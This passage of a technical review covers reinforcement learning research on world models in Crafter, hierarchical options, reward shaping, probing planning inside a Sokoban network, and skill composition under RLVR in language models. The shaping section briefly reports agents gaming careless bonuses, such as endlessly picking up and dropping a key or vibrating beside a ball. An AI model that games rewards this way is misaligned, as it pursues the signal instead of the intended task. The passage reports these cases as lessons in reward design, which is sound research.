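Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, reported that their agent, EMERALD, was the first to exceed the human experts' score in Crafter within 10 million steps. It scored 58.1% and unlocked every achievement at least once during evaluation. EMERALD had ten times the standard training budget, so its result isn't comparable with those of Moon and colleagues.

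The best result found for the standard budget comes from Kim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models*. They used Craftax-classic, a much faster version of Crafter with the same rules and achievements:

| Player | Average reward (% of maximum) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 65.0 | 50.5% |
| DreamerV3 | 53.2 | 14.5% |
| Previous best agent (2025) | 67.4 | 27.9% |
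| Kim and colleagues' agent | 72.5 | 35.6% |

The new agent collects about 16 rewards per episode, compared with about 14 for human experts, but the humans have a much higher score. The agent is therefore more reliable on the common achievements but still seldom reaches the rare ones, including the last in the chain.

Both advances came from more accurate world models, and neither agent plans over a graph of achievements. Burchi and Timofte noticed that DreamerV3's reconstructed images sometimes left out diamonds and arrows, which makes it hard for the actor to learn to approach diamonds or dodge arrows. Their agent, EMERALD, keeps more spatial detail. In Kim and colleagues' starting model, objects could vanish, multiply or turn into something else as it predicted further ahead. They added a step that decides, for each patch of the next image, whether to copy a patch from the previous image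 or generate a new one. This raised the score from 27.2% to 35.6% with the rest of the system and its settings unchanged. So an agent may fail at a long chain because it can't see or predict the objects in it, even if it has no difficulty with the order of the steps.

In Minecraft, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds purely from recorded data. It substantially outperformed OpenAI's earlier VPT agent with a hundredth of the data. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, Dreamer 4 trained its world model on 2,500 hours of human play with recorded keyboard and mouse actions. It then learned to imitate the players and improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model, using rewards specific to Minecraft. Because the recordings already showed people carrying out many of the steps,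 this result is less informative than DreamerV3's about how an agent could find such a chain of prerequisites itself.

### Options and bottleneck states

None of the successful agents so far has a separate level for choosing subgoals. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning* adds one, usually through options. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (1999), Sutton, Precup and Singh define an option by the situations in which the agent may start it, the policy the agent follows while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each situation. With a "go to the table" option, for example, the agent could start anywhere, walk towards the nearest table and stop on arrival.

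The agent learns a value for each option in the same way as for a single action. Suppose it starts option o, which runs for k steps, earns rewards r₁ to rₖ and ends in situation s′. The agent then moves its estimate for o towards

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) rₖ + γ^k max Q(s′, o′)

where γ is the discount per step and the last term uses the value of the best option o′ available in s′. One such update carries value back across all k steps. If the only reward is 20 steps away, single-step updates need at least 20 rounds to carry its influence back to the start, while options of five steps need four. This is the same saving that Zhai and colleagues found for rewarded subgoals in value iteration, but here it requires no extra reward.

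Someone still has to choose where the options should lead. A natural choice is a *bottleneck state*, a place that many routes have to pass through. Suppose a single doorway joins two rooms of 25 cells each. Of the 1,225 possible pairs of cells, 625 have one cell in each room, so the doorway is on the shortest route between 51% of all pairs, far more than a typical cell in either room.

Researchers have found bottlenecks in several ways. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning using Diverse Density*, looked for states that occur on successful attempts but not on unsuccessful ones. Q-Cut (Menache, Mannor and Shimkin, 2002) builds a graph of the transitions the agent has seen and looks for the few connections whose removal would split the graph into two large parts, such as the connection on one side of the doorway in the example. The agent then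 learns an option for reaching the bottleneck.

Both methods find a bottleneck only after the agent has passed through it, since a graph of one room doesn't show that there is a second. They can help the agent come back, or reach a different goal in the same rooms, but not find the doorway the first time. In crafting games, moreover, the important bottlenecks are items the agent must have. In Crafter, as *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) explains, the agent needs a stone pickaxe to get iron. It can make the pickaxe beside any table, so the graph would have to connect inventory states rather than map positions.

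### Chosen subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge

If the designer supplies the subgoals, the agent only has to learn how to reach them and when each is useful. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. In the first room, the player climbs down ladders and avoids a skull to reach a key worth 100 points, then returns to open a door worth 300. DQN, the standard deep Q-learning agent of the time, scored 0, and the best comparable system averaged about 4 points.

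The h-DQN agent has two levels. The upper level, or *meta-controller*, takes the screen as input and picks an object as the current goal. The lower level, or *controller*, chooses joystick actions until the game character reaches that object or dies. The controller receives an internal reward for reaching the chosen object, while the meta-controller learns only from the game's points. The controller can therefore practise reaching a ladder long before the agent scores any points.

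Kulkarni and colleagues hand-built a detector for the ladders, doors and key on the screen. They first trained the controller for about 2.3 million steps on randomly chosen goals. After another 2 million steps of training both levels together, the agent regularly earned about 400 points by fetching the key and opening the door. It learned to reach easy objects first, such as the middle ladder, and chose the key more often as training went on.

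The agent discovered that the key was worth fetching, but it did not discover for itself that keys, ladders and doors were the objects to consider as goals. If every pixel on the screen had been a possible goal, the same method would have had far more goals to practise. Kulkarni and colleagues say that solving the whole game would also require the agent to find objects by itself, remember what it has done and abandon an option partway through.

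A smaller experiment in the same paper had six states in a row and no detector. The agent starts in the second state. Moving left always works, but moving right works only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The episode ends at the first state, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 if it hasn't. An agent that picks left or right at random reaches the sixth state in 1 of 121 episodes on average. Ordinary Q-learning learned to go straight left and earn 0.01. The hierarchical agent, which could choose any state as a goal, averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is 0.208, because an agent that always tries to go right reaches the sixth state only one time in five.

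### When options save experience and when they waste it

The benefit of options depends on how well they fit the task. Suppose an agent starts at the closed end of a corridor and has to reach a point 20 cells away. If it chooses a direction at random at every step, it needs 400 steps on average, because it keeps undoing its progress. If it instead chooses at random between two options that move it five cells left or right, it needs 16 choices on average, or 80 steps. The options reduce the number of steps only because they keep the agent moving in one direction for longer, since they contain no information about where the goal is.

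Now suppose the agent has to stop on the third cell to pick up a key. With single steps, it gets there after 9 steps on average. With only the five-cell options, it never stops there because it always stops at multiples of five, so designers usually keep the single actions alongside the options.

That protects the agent from missing the goal, but a longer list of choices makes random exploration slower. If there are four actions and a task needs three particular ones in a row, an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 64 attempts. Adding 16 options that don't help reduces this to once in 8,000. Adding a single option that performs all three actions in order instead raises it to about one in five. DreamCoder's library poses the same problem for program search.

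McGovern, Sutton and Fagg found in *Roles of Macro-Actions in Accelerating Reinforcement Learning* (1997) that fixed sequences of actions sped up learning in some tasks and slowed it down in others. Jong, Hester and Stone found in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that the standard ways of adding options helped only in limited circumstances.

Badly chosen subgoals can be worse than none, even when the agent only receives a bonus for visiting them. Modhe and colleagues gave their agent a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places. When they concentrated it on places picked out by DIAYN, another method of learning skills without reward, the success rate in their six large rooms fell from 86.8% to 0.1%. Even weighting the bonus with an untrained network gave a success rate of 79.5%.

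Options also have to be compatible with each other. *Self-supervised Reinforcement Learning with Independently Controllable Subgoals* (Zadaianchuk, Martius and Yang, 2021) gives the example of a robot that moves other objects while taking one from a stack, undoing a subgoal it had already reached. The paper's agent estimates which objects affect which others, then learns to move each one while disturbing the rest as little as possible. This is less of a problem in crafting games, because a pickaxe stays in the inventory once the agent has made it. But crafting uses up materials, so an agent that makes a sword may have no wood left for the next pickaxe.

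Finally, the agent needs experience to learn the options. If this takes 1 million steps and the options then save 200,000 steps per task, the agent makes up for the 1 million steps after five tasks. For a single task, options can reduce the total number of steps only if learning them also speeds up that task, as it did in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent without them hardly ever scored.

### Is it the hierarchy or the exploration?

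The corridor example suggests that options help mainly by making an agent explore more persistently. Nachum, Tang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019), using simulated four-legged robots that had to find their way through mazes or push blocks. In the hierarchical agents, an upper level set a new goal every few steps and a lower level tried to reach it.

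Such an agent differs from an ordinary one mainly in how it explores and learns. It explores by committing to a goal for several steps. Its upper level learns to choose among goals instead of joint movements, using rewards added up over several steps. To separate the two effects, Nachum and colleagues let a hierarchical agent collect experience and trained an ordinary agent on the same data. The ordinary agent came close to the hierarchical one, especially when it also learned from rewards added up over several steps. So most of the hierarchical agent's advantage came from the data it collected.

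Nachum and colleagues then tried to get similar data without a hierarchy. One method alternated between a policy for the task and a second policy that practised reaching random places. Another trained several ordinary policies and switched between them at random every few steps. Both methods made the agent persist in one kind of behaviour for a while and were competitive with the hierarchical agents. They conclude that most of the benefit of hierarchy in these tasks comes from better exploration.

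This conclusion applies to agents that learn one task from scratch. The experiments gave the agents little chance to benefit from reusing a skill in a second task, and reuse is the other main reason to learn skills. *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2020) addresses reuse directly, though not as a reply to Nachum and colleagues. It proves that a hierarchical learner can need less experience when an environment has repeating parts, such as a building with many identical rooms. The agent can apply what it learns in one room to all the others, just as a shared skill gets training signal from every task that uses it.

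The two results are compatible. In a single maze with no repeated parts, there is nothing to reuse, and an agent that explores well enough hardly needs a hierarchy. Crafter does have repeated parts, since an agent needs wood for many tools and food in every episode. But an ordinary network can reuse what it has learned about wood without a separate level for choosing subgoals, which may be why PPO and world-model agents do well there.

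### Bonuses that an agent can collect forever

The simplest way to supply a subgoal is to reward the agent for reaching it, but a careless bonus can change the best policy, as it did in Zhai and colleagues' grid. Suppose a key is either on the floor or in the agent's hand. The agent can pick it up, drop it and, while holding it, open a door that ends the episode. Opening the door gives a reward of 1, each action takes one step, and the discount γ is 0.9. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 for each pickup, the agent does best to keep picking up the key and dropping it forever. The discounted bonuses add up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …, or about 5.3, whereas picking up the key once and opening the door earns only 1.9.

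Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to give a hint without changing the best policy. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent thus earns a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and loses it when it moves back. In the example, let the potential be 1 with the key in hand and 0 with the key on the floor or after the episode has ended. Picking up the key then gives a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and dropping it gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The penalty comes one step later, so its discounted value is −0.9, and the loop earns 0 in total.

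| What the agent does | No bonus | Bonus for each pickup | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key and open the door | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Pick up and drop the key forever | 0 | 5.3 | 0 |

When the discounted bonuses along any route are summed, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so after T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. In an endless episode, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as the potentials are bounded. In an episode that ends, the designer has to set the final potential to 0. Every policy's total then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also prove that no other bonus of this kind is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works.

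Bonuses led to unintended behaviour in two reported cases. In one, an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal received a bonus for moving towards it but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles near the start. In the other, a simulated football player rewarded for touching the ball stayed beside it and vibrated, touching it as often as possible.

A potential helps most when it matches the true value of each state. The true value is 1 when the agent holds the key, because it is one step from a reward of 1, and 0.9 when the key is on the floor. If the designer uses these values as potentials, picking up the key and opening the door each give a total reward of 0, while dropping the key gives 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19. The agent learns at once that dropping the key is a mistake. But a designer who knew all the true values would already have solved the task.

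Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning with a table of values, adding a potential-based bonus has the same effect as using the potentials as initial value estimates. The bonus is therefore a form of inductive bias. It affects which actions the agent tries first and how soon it finds the best policy, but not which policy is best.

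The milestone rewards in Crafter and Minecraft prevent the endless loop in another way, because an agent can earn each one only once per episode. Without discounting, they are almost a potential-based bonus whose potential is the number of milestones reached so far, except that the agent keeps the bonus when the episode ends. An agent can therefore do well by collecting easy achievements that bring it no closer to a diamond, and this may even be the best policy for a Crafter agent that is unlikely to survive the trip underground.

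## Sokoban: whether a network represents its subgoals

Moon and colleagues could often predict an expert's next achievement from the activity of a PPO network, but this didn't show that the network used the information. Researchers have tested for such use in the puzzle game Sokoban. They read a network's future moves from its memory, change the memory, and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

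In Sokoban, the player moves around a small warehouse and walks into boxes to push them onto targets. The version in these studies has four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. The player can't pull boxes, so a single careless push, even at the start, can make a level unsolvable. A box in a corner can never leave it, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box against an outer wall can move along the wall but never away from it, so the level is lost if that box has to go on a target elsewhere.

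In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their agents 10 points for solving a level, 1 point for each box pushed onto a target and −1 for each box pushed off one, with a small penalty for every step. The agent is therefore rewarded for the push that puts a box on a target, but gets no reward for the instrumental subgoals before it, which are walking to the correct side of the box and making the earlier pushes. A rewarded push can still be a mistake if the first box to reach a target blocks the way for the others.

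Their network is called a *deep repeated ConvLSTM*, or DRC. An LSTM is a network with a memory that it updates at every step. In a ConvLSTM, this memory has the same layout as the board. Each square has its own set of numbers, and the network updates every square with the same small filters, which take input only from that square and its neighbours. The main version, DRC(3,3), has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each pass is called a *tick*. The memory then carries over to the next move.

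Guez and colleagues trained the network with a policy gradient method. The network has no separate world model and no built-in procedure for listing possible moves or comparing their consequences. It still solved 99% of ordinary test levels after a billion steps of training.

### Extra computation before the first move

If a network plans, more time to compute should help it. To test this, Guez and colleagues made a trained network's first few actions have no effect, so that it processed the same board again before its first real move. This improved performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, which they had selected by discarding any that a weaker network could solve in ten attempts. A simpler LSTM, whose memory isn't laid out like the board, did not improve.

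Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) and found a similar gain, 4.7% from six idle steps. On the levels that the network solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the time. The extra computation seems to help largely by keeping the network from taking a quick reward that stops it from completing the level.

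The network also gained computation time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step carried a penalty. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. Making the network idle for six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of these early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained new networks that could stand still at a lower penalty than moving. Standing still replaced many of the circling steps, and the combined number of standing and circling steps stayed roughly the same. So most of the circling probably gives the network more time to compute, though some of it may be accidental.

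This behaviour fits planning, but a set of learned rules of thumb might also work better after a few more rounds of computation.

### Reading future pushes from the memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used *linear probes* to look for plans inside a DRC(3,3). A linear probe is a classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input, computes one weighted sum for each possible answer, and picks the answer with the largest sum. Training the probe doesn't change the network.

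One of their probes predicted, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it: up, down, left, right or never. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The correct answers came from the agent's later moves. Each probe's input was the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, so with five possible answers it had only 160 weights.

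A probe might compute the answer from the positions of boxes and walls, even if the network hadn't. To test for this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board itself, and it did far worse. Giving the original probes the neighbouring squares' memory as well hardly improved them. The network therefore seems to store information about a push at the square where the push will happen.

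Taufeeque and colleagues trained similar probes in their 2024 study and tested them on the hardest set of levels. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the real cases and gives few false positives. The probe for box pushes scored 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted pushes for all squares as arrows, the arrows usually formed paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often for several boxes at once. In one level, the first path led a box down a corridor to a nearby target. There, the box would have kept the agent from getting behind it or reaching another box. Over the next few ticks, the path changed to a longer one that worked.

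Bush and colleagues built these levels to make the paths easy to see, so they are illustrations more than tests. Stronger evidence comes from a measurement over 1,000 episodes that began with five idle steps. The probes' scores rose over the 15 extra ticks, so the paths in the agent's memory moved closer to what it later did.

### Changing the memory to change the route

An accurate probe shows that a network's activity contains some information, but not that the network uses it. In Sokoban, a network's memory could encode the agent's future pushes as a by-product of some other calculation. Researchers can test for this by changing the memory and observing what the agent does.

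A probe's weights for one answer, such as "right", form a list of 32 numbers. Bush and colleagues added this list, w, to the 32 numbers g that the network stores for a square:

g ← g + w

This makes the memory more similar to its state when a push to the right is coming. They tested it in levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random lists of similar size.

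| What they redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route, with the probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own route, with random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box, with the probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The route of a box, with random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random lists. Perhaps disturbing the squares on the short route sometimes pushes the agent onto the long one. But the probe's weights worked much better, and the decoded paths also switched to the long route.

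Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding test in 2024. They used ordinary hard levels instead of specially built ones and tried to change individual moves. They also compared how well each probe predicted the future with how often changing the memory had the intended effect:

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Intervention had the intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% |
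| Direction of the agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Which box the agent will push next | 74.2% | 5.5% |
| Which target it will fill next | 54.3% | 4.6% |

A researcher can use a probe to read which box is next, but can hardly use it to control the network. Only the probe for box pushes had a strong effect. Many of its failures seem to be pushes that would have trapped the box. Its success rate rose from 49.3% to 82.5% when Taufeeque and colleagues counted a success if any of the three other directions worked.

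The low figure for the agent's own moves seems to contradict Bush and colleagues, who redirected the agent more than 90% of the time. The difference probably comes from the levels. A later analysis by Taufeeque's group found that the network uses its record of the agent's moves only when the agent isn't pushing a box. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent had to walk to a distant group of boxes before it could push any, whereas the 2024 test included moves with and without pushing.

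Bush and colleagues repeated parts of their intervention at every step. In the 2024 experiments, when the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it instead. An artificially added push therefore didn't become a lasting goal, which is what we would expect if the network keeps recalculating its subgoals from the positions of the boxes and targets.

### How the network builds a path

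The later analysis, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), traced how the weights produce these paths. The network's three layers have 96 *channels* in total, each of which holds one number per square of the board. In 59 of them, the numbers directly record future movements and can be read without a probe. For example, a strong value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from that square.

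To test whether these 59 channels matter, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what they carried over from one step to the next, which cut the number of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

Changing the channels directly also gave more control than the earlier probes. For the agent's moves, the success rate rose from 20.7% to 53.2%, again counting any alternative direction as a success. For box pushes, it rose only from 82.5% to 86.3%, which is within the margin of error. Taufeeque and colleagues say control improved because the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

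The network builds its paths with filters that pass values between neighbouring squares:

1. Some filters detect boxes and targets and start a path next to them.
2. Others extend the path by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. The filters for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls add negative values. The extension filters carry these back along the path, which erases a dead end and lets another route grow.
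4. If two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps by interfering with them. When they made the negative values positive, the neighbouring part of the path remained in 85.1% of cases for channels covering the distant future and 48.9% for channels covering the next ten or so moves. When they removed the filters that let two directions compete, two equally good routes both stayed active.

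The separate channels for near and distant moves let the network plan two pushes in different directions from the same square. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the agent has made the earlier one, and then appears in the short-term channel.

The network favours the path that connects a box to a target first. This is usually the shortest path, which the step penalty rewards, but the network doesn't seem to compare lengths. To test whether length mattered, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one.

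It is less clear whether this counts as search. The 2024 paper defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. It found no sign of such evaluation and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search. The 2025 paper compares the strength of a path to an estimate of its value, and calls the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. The experiments clearly support competition between routes, but they give weaker support to the comparison with value, because the strength of a path doesn't reflect the penalty for its length. The researchers also can't yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

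### What favoured planning over memorised reactions

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with other networks on ordinary test levels. Some of these had a planning method built into their structure:

| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | 25% | 92% |
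| I2A, which uses a learned world model | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a board layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC, with a built-in search tree | 1% | 57% |
| VIN, with built-in value iteration | 12% | 56% |

The built-in planners did poorly here, but VIN also had far fewer weights than the DRC. On the simpler task of finding a way through a grid of obstacles, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps, compared with 30% for the DRC. A built-in planning method can improve sample efficiency when it fits the task.

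The layout of the DRC's memory probably matters most, because the filters that extend paths are trained on every square of the board. The LSTM without this layout learned slowly and gained nothing from extra time.

Memory and repetition seem less essential. A probe for box pushes scored 84.5% on the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024, about as high as on their DRC. The ResNet builds its plan from layer to layer but has to start again at every move, so it can't use idle steps to improve the plan. After 2 billion steps of training, it solved 59.4% of medium levels, compared with 76.6% for the DRC. In Guez and colleagues' experiments, a DRC with nine layers and no repetition learned more slowly at first than DRC(3,3) but eventually did slightly better, solving 94% of medium levels compared with 91.5%.

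The variety of training levels also affected performance. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 different levels. With 10,000 training levels, DRC(3,3)'s success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5 points, so the smaller network relied more on memorisation. Networks trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share even of their own training levels than networks trained on more levels did. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large collection of levels acts as a natural curriculum.

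The basic mechanism appears early in training. In the network that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed in 2025, directions already competed with each other after 19 million of 2 billion training steps, and four other training runs produced similar channels and filters. In their earlier study, most of the benefit from idle steps appeared within 70 million training steps. On medium levels, this benefit later shrank slowly, perhaps because the network had learned better when to take extra time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million training steps for the first 50 million and found that copies with more accurate probes also gained more from idle steps. This is consistent with the represented plans producing the gain, but probe accuracy and the gain could both increase simply because the network gets better at the game.

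Sokoban may favour planning because a single hasty push can make a level unsolvable. But Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC that plays Mini PacMan, a game of collecting food and avoiding ghosts. None of these studies varied how many mistakes are permanent while keeping the rest of the game the same, so it's unclear how much permanent mistakes contribute to planning.

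## Combining skills in language models trained by reinforcement learning

The Sokoban network keeps its plans in its memory, so researchers have to find them with probes or trace them through the weights, whereas a language model can write out its intermediate results in words before it answers. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks only the final answer. Intermediate results are instrumental subgoals in this setting because they earn no reward themselves, but a wrong one usually makes the final answer wrong.

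Before RLVR starts, the model already has many separate skills from pretraining. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR can teach it to combine these skills in new ways, or only makes it more likely to use combinations it already produced occasionally. As with the parities, an atomic task needs one skill and a composite task needs several.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning teaches composition. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 25 functions that change a string of characters. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another puts brackets around each letter. Applied in that order, they turn "hello" into "helo" and then into «h»«e»«l»«o». The functions have uninformative names, such as func_16.

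Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw the code of one function at a time and worked out its output for many strings. Yuan and colleagues kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model to reproduce the solutions from the function's name alone. Training a model on its own correct attempts is called *rejection fine-tuning*. In the second stage, the model saw only function names and received a reward for the right final string. Yuan and colleagues used one group of functions for this stage and the other for the tests.

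A model that practised only single functions in the second stage got about 90% of them right. At that accuracy per function, it would have solved about 73% of three-function problems, but it solved almost none. Practice on pairs of functions raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, although the model never trained on chains that long. Rejection fine-tuning on the same pairs improved accuracy on three-function problems by less than one percentage point.

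Reinforcement learning on pairs also changed the kinds of errors. Without it, more than half of the answers to three-function problems ignored the composition, for example by analysing only one function, and over a third misread how the functions fitted together. After this training, no answers ignored the composition, and the most common error was a mistake within a single function.

The ability also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Yuan and colleagues first taught a model the basic skills of both tasks by rejection fine-tuning, after which it solved about 17% of Countdown problems with three numbers. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and a mixture that included pairs of string functions raised it to 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown skills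 failed completely.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) came to a different conclusion with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their task is arithmetic modulo 11, which uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and starts again at 0 after 10, so 10 + 10 is 9. Each problem assigns new symbols to the numbers. Some problems ask for the result of a series of steps, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A composite problem chains several of these problems. For example, the first part might ask which number times 5 gives 5, and the second which number plus that answer gives 1.

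Krishnamurthy and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train two groups of models to imitate worked solutions. One group saw solutions to ordinary problems and two-part composite problems, while the other saw only solutions to ordinary problems. Both groups then received reinforcement learning on composite problems with three to five parts. The first group improved substantially, but the second didn't improve at all, despite having the skills for each part. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result and conclude that, in their setting, reinforcement learning extends a model's ability to combine skills but doesn't teach it from scratch.

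### What could explain the conflict

The two designs differ in many ways at once:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Krishnamurthy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 billion weights | 1.5 billion weights |
| Supervised examples | about 116,000 | 2,048, repeated 20 times |
| Problems for reinforcement learning | 50,000 | 1,024 |
| Attempts per problem at each step | 16 | 8 |
| Shortest composite problem in reinforcement learning | 2 functions | 3 parts |
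| Possible answers | any string | 11 symbols |

The length of the shortest composite problem is probably the most important difference. If a model solves a two-function problem in 10% of its attempts, 81% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success to learn from. If it solves a three-part problem in 0.1% of its attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a properly solved one. The two-part examples in the supervised data may therefore have helped in the same way as Prakash and Buvanesh's easier puzzles. A direct test, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not try, would start reinforcement learning with two-part problems and leave them out of the supervised data.

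Lucky guesses may also matter. With 11 symbols, a random guess is right 9% of the time. If a model composes correctly in one attempt out of 1,000 and otherwise guesses, only about 1% of its rewarded attempts use the right method, so the reward is weak evidence that composing helps. In Yuan and colleagues' task, a random string is almost never right, so nearly every reward follows a correct composition. Other figures from Krishnamurthy and colleagues fit this explanation. Models that had learned only one way of solving problems scored between 10% and 12% on long problems that suited the other way, which is little better than guessing, and reinforcement learning did not change those scores.

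The models may also have differed in what they knew about composition beforehand. Yuan and colleagues hid what the functions do, but func_15(func_16(x)) is ordinary programming notation, and Llama had probably seen a great deal of code in pretraining. Leaving compositions out of the supervised dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has never seen them. A chain of symbol puzzles is less familiar, and twenty passes through a small set of single problems could also have trained the smaller model to stop after one part.

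### Practising parts or whole tasks

In both experiments, practising the parts alone was not enough. He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this more broadly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using data structures, which are ways for programs to organise stored information. An atomic task is a single operation, such as inserting 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], which gives [1, 2, 4, 3] because counting starts at 0. A composite task is a series of operations, each applied to the result of the one before.

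He et al. found that training on atomic tasks usually improved atomic performance but did little for composite tasks, while training on composite tasks improved composite performance and generally kept or improved atomic performance. This asymmetry appeared in three models from different developers. It was stronger when a series mixed insertions with deletions than when it repeated insertions, and strongest when the model had to work out several branches separately and merge them later. In the branching case, all models were almost perfect on the atomic tasks, but the one trained on atomic tasks dropped to nearly zero on composite tasks as the problems grew.

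He and colleagues give two reasons why the atomic model, which was trained on single operations, failed on composite problems. Small errors add up, so a model that gets each operation right 99% of the time completes a series of 30 correctly only 74% of the time. Later operations also start from structures that single-operation training may never have included, such as a very lopsided tree. The comparison favours the composite model, which got more practice because both models trained for the same number of steps and each composite problem includes several operations. Extra practice can't be the whole explanation, though, since the atomic model failed even where it had mastered the operations.

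*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar weakness in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%, but in almost all cases the models still failed at problems that required combining two of them. The training data excluded every such problem, so training never rewarded the models for combining skills.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, measured how much composite practice adds, using 24 of the string functions. They started from a single model that had imitated solutions to three-function problems, gave it 300 steps of reinforcement learning on one of two kinds of problem, and tested it on new four-function problems:

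| Reinforcement learning | Accuracy with four functions |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Single functions | 14.8% |
| Three-function problems | 42.6% |

They then removed eight of the 24 functions from the reinforcement learning data but kept them in the supervised data. The model became less accurate on problems that used these functions. Restoring them as single-function problems did not help much with longer chains, but restoring them inside compositions recovered much of the lost accuracy. So the ability to combine skills is only partly general, and a model also needs practice combining the particular skills involved. This qualifies but doesn't contradict Yuan and colleagues' success with functions outside the practice group, because their model still failed on most three-function problems.

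Kong and colleagues saw the same with *routing*, the rule that decides which earlier results a step uses. For instance, one rule gives the third step only the first step's output, while another gives it the outputs of both the first and the second. When they left a rule out of reinforcement learning, performance on problems with that rule fell, and short compositions restored it better than long ones did.

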